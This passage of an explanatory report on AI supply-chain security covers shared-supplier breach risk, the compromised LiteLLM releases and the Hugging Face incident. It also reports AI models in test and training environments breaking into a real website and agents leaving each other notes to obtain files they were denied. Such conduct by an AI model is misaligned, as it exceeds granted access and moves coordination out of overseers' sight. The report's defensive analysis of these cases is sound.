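This incident was one of several that came from the same supplier. All four incidents that Anthropic assessed happened in tests built by one partner. On 29 July the testing firm Irregular told OpenAI that a misconfigured environment had let OpenAI's models reach the internet too. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real site. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular also communicated about related incidents at other labs from the same environment. Ofonagoro (2026) reports that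 incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta involved the same testing vendor.

### Why a shared supplier makes failures larger

Suppose 1,000 firms each face a 1 per cent risk of a breach every year, and the risks are independent. On average, ten firms suffer a breach each year. The actual number varies, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{1000\times 0.01\times 0.99}\approx 3.1,$$

so most years bring between 4 and 16 breaches. The chance of more than 20 is below 1 in 500.

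Now suppose that all 1,000 firms depend on one supplier with the same 1 per cent risk, and that a breach there reaches every customer. The expected number is still $0.01\times 1000=10$ a year, but the standard deviation is now

$$1000\times\sqrt{0.01\times 0.99}\approx 99.5.$$

If 1,000 firms share a supplier that has a 1 per cent chance of a breach each year, then on average nothing happens in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year all 1,000 firms are hit together. They then compete for the same investigators and replacement suppliers. Ten years without a breach is also weak evidence that the supplier is secure, because a supplier with this level of risk has about a 90 per cent chance of going that long without one.

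Sharing a supplier can still be sensible. A specialist may protect its systems much better than a small firm could. If it cuts the annual risk from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, the expected number of victims among a thousand firms falls from ten to two. Whether that is worth a small chance of all the firms being hit at once depends on what they do. A thousand shops could probably accept that chance more easily than a thousand hospitals in the same country.

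A breach at a supplier rarely reaches every customer. In October, the malicious LiteLLM package was available on PyPI for 104 minutes. A firm that installed the latest version once a week, at a random time, had about a 1 per cent chance of installing it then. A firm whose automated systems fetched the latest version every hour was certain to get the malware. Quick action by PyPI therefore protects firms that update occasionally, but does little for those that update constantly.

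Most deployers also depend on more than one supplier. With 50 suppliers, each with an independent 1 per cent risk, the chance that at least one has a breach in a year is

$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 39\%.$$

A deployer that replaces one shared supplier with several smaller ones may have more security incidents, but each incident should do less damage if the suppliers can't access each other's data.

### Flaws, agents and late notice

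A supplier can pass on a fault even when there is no attacker. In July, LiteLLM released two versions that interfered with the reuse of earlier work in some Claude coding sessions. Customers who reported the problem were paying two to three times as much for the same usage. The answers were still correct, so a test of their quality would have missed the fault. A flaw in a base model can also spread to the firms that fine-tune it, because they all start with the same weights and fine-tuning doesn't always remove the flaw.

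Attackers can also reach organisations through an AI company's official software. In May, attackers put malware in a version of Mistral AI's Python package as part of a campaign that affected more than 170 other packages. LiteLLM was unaffected because it connects to Mistral's service directly, without the package. A deployer could have installed this malware in order to use a model even if the model's training data was perfectly clean.

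Agents make a stolen credential more valuable. A chatbot that only answers questions has little to steal, but an agent may be able to read email, change code or make payments, and a thief who obtains its login may be able to do the same. The October malware searched for the login files of several coding tools, including Codex, Claude and Gemini. An agent can also cause damage without a thief, as the breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models showed.

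Deployers may hear about a failure long after it happened. One of Anthropic's four incidents took place in January 2026, but the company found it only in August, while collecting records for METR's investigation. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for other incidents and found none as severe. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, detected unauthorised activity in one of its own tests on 28 July and told OpenAI six days later, on 3 August. Even a delay of days can be too long, because a thief can use a stolen password within hours.

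Early notices can also be wrong. On the day of the October attack, LiteLLM suspected that the attacker had found engineers' tokens in the logs of an internal system. Two days later it published the account involving the unrevoked master key and said some of its first statements were inaccurate or incomplete. The immediate advice to replace all credentials was right under either account, but a firm that had looked only for the suspected flaw might have missed the real one.

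### Whether anyone altered a deployed model's training data

None of these cases shows that anyone altered a deployed model's training data. Hugging Face looked for changes to its public datasets and models and found no evidence of any. No public evidence of tampering has appeared in the Mercor case, but an attacker who planted examples in a customer's dataset would have had no reason to announce it. Experiments have planted a simple backdoor with as few as 250 documents.

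One of the security failures may have influenced training by accident. In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs started leaving notes for each other in the package store, asking for files they couldn't reach. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach trained while agents could exchange these notes and access the internet without authorisation, so it may have learned from attempts that did so. OpenAI did not intend to release the model and stopped training it on 25 July.

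A dataset audit would have been little help with most of these failures. The table gives a judgement for each.

| Failure | What a dataset audit could have found | Ordinary security that would probably have helped |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | Nothing | Fixed versions of the tools used to publish software, and short-lived tokens |
| LiteLLM, October | Nothing | Revoking the leaked key and keeping the stricter release rule |
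| Mercor | Changes to delivered examples, if there were any | Fixed software versions and separate storage for each customer |
| Hugging Face | Malicious code in a dataset file | Opening untrusted files only on isolated machines |
| Message board in OpenAI's training runs | Notes between agents in the training logs | Separate credentials for each agent |
| Claude Mythos 5 package | Nothing | Disconnecting the test from the internet |

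In the Hugging Face case, an auditor who read only the text of the dataset could have missed the danger, which was in how the file made other software behave. An auditor who opened the file with similarly vulnerable software might even have run the attacker's code on a machine that held other clients' data.

### What deployers can do

A deployer can apply the official guidance on preventing tampering, hosted by the FBI's internet-crime centre, to data it stores and model files it downloads. It can't apply the guidance to the training data of a model it only accesses over the internet, so it has to combine its own checks with suppliers' promises.

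A digital signature shows that a file came from the holder of a particular key and hasn't changed since. This helps users detect a file that was swapped on its way to them, but the compromised October version of LiteLLM had a valid signature because the project's own release system had "built, signed and published" it. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the official source code for that version contained no malware, so a deployer who reviewed the public code would have approved the release.

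The build records for the container image, a ready-to-run form of the program, named its source as "Berri-AI/litellm", with a hyphen that is not in the real repository's name. An automatic check of the recorded source against the expected one could have rejected the image despite its signature. Deployers should therefore check where signed software was built, as well as who signed it.

Pinning dependencies to exact versions would have protected many LiteLLM users. A lock file lists the exact version of every package an application needs, with a hash of each. The installer rejects anything else, so a malicious new release has no effect on an application until someone updates the list. PyPI points out that a list of version numbers without hashes isn't enough. Labels can also be misleading. For more than two hours in October, the image tags "latest" and "main-stable" both pointed to the malicious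 version.

Deployers can also configure their software to wait before installing new releases. PyPI gives three days as an example. Its staff quarantined the March versions in less than three hours and the October one in less than two, so even a one-day delay would have avoided both. Waiting works partly because other users don't wait. If everyone delayed by three days, researchers who scan new releases would still find some malware, but there would be fewer victims to report the rest.

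Staying on an old version also carries risks. LiteLLM versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 had a flaw in how the gateway checked users' keys. A firm that stayed on the version released just before the March attack avoided the malware but kept this flaw. PyPI therefore recommends combining a delay before updating with a scanner for known weaknesses, so that urgent security fixes can skip the wait.

Download counts roughly indicate how many users follow this advice. PyPI estimates from March's downloads that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version automatically. In October, LiteLLM had about 23 million downloads a week, or roughly 237,000 in a typical 104 minutes. The malicious version's 49,000 downloads were about a fifth of that. Users may have become more careful after March, but the two counts come from different sources and times of day. They also measure downloads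 rather than organisations, and a single company can account for thousands.

A bill of materials would help a deployer find out whether it had the malicious version. It lists every component in a product, including those that other components install. For an AI product, it should also name the model and its version, any datasets used for fine-tuning, and the companies that host or deliver the model. With this list, a security team can search all its products for "LiteLLM 1.107.0" in minutes and find copies it may not know about because other programs installed them. The list is less useful further up the chain, because a hospital's bill of materials is unlikely to name the contractor that wrote a model's training examples unless the developer supplied that information.

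Deployers should also run their own tests each time a supplier changes the model or the software around it. A fixed set of real tasks can reveal worse answers, and recording cost and speed would have exposed LiteLLM's July fault. Such tests are unlikely to find a backdoor whose trigger the deployer doesn't know. As a precaution, deployers can limit what a misbehaving agent can do, for instance by giving it read-only access and a separate key with a spending cap. The cap would also limit the bill if a thief used the key to run AI models.

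When Hugging Face investigated the attack, the commercial models it tried first refused to analyse it, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face recommends having such a model ready before an incident.

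Contracts can cover some of what a deployer can't test. A deployer could ask for notice within a fixed number of hours, a current list of subcontractors, and the conclusions of any outside audit of the training data. It should also ask the supplier to keep copies of its logs where an intruder can't delete them. In October the attacker used a third engineer's account to erase the records of the release, which left investigators with less evidence. Large customers can negotiate these terms, but a small firm usually has to accept the supplier's standard ones. A user of free software normally has no contract to enforce. LiteLLM plans to give organisations on its private registry fixes for the most severe flaws before it announces them publicly, so other users will learn about those flaws later.

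Insurance can pay for investigators and lost business, but shared suppliers make the risk hard to insure. If each breach in the example of 1,000 firms costs $1 million, the average loss is $10 million a year with or without a shared supplier. An insurer that covers all the firms can expect to pay close to that every year if the risks are independent, but if the firms share one supplier, it usually pays nothing and has a 1 per cent chance each year of owing $1 billion. An insurer may respond by capping what it pays for a single event or by excluding failures at suppliers. A deployer should check whether its policy covers a breach that began at another company, and whether the full limit is still available when hundreds of other customers claim at the same time.
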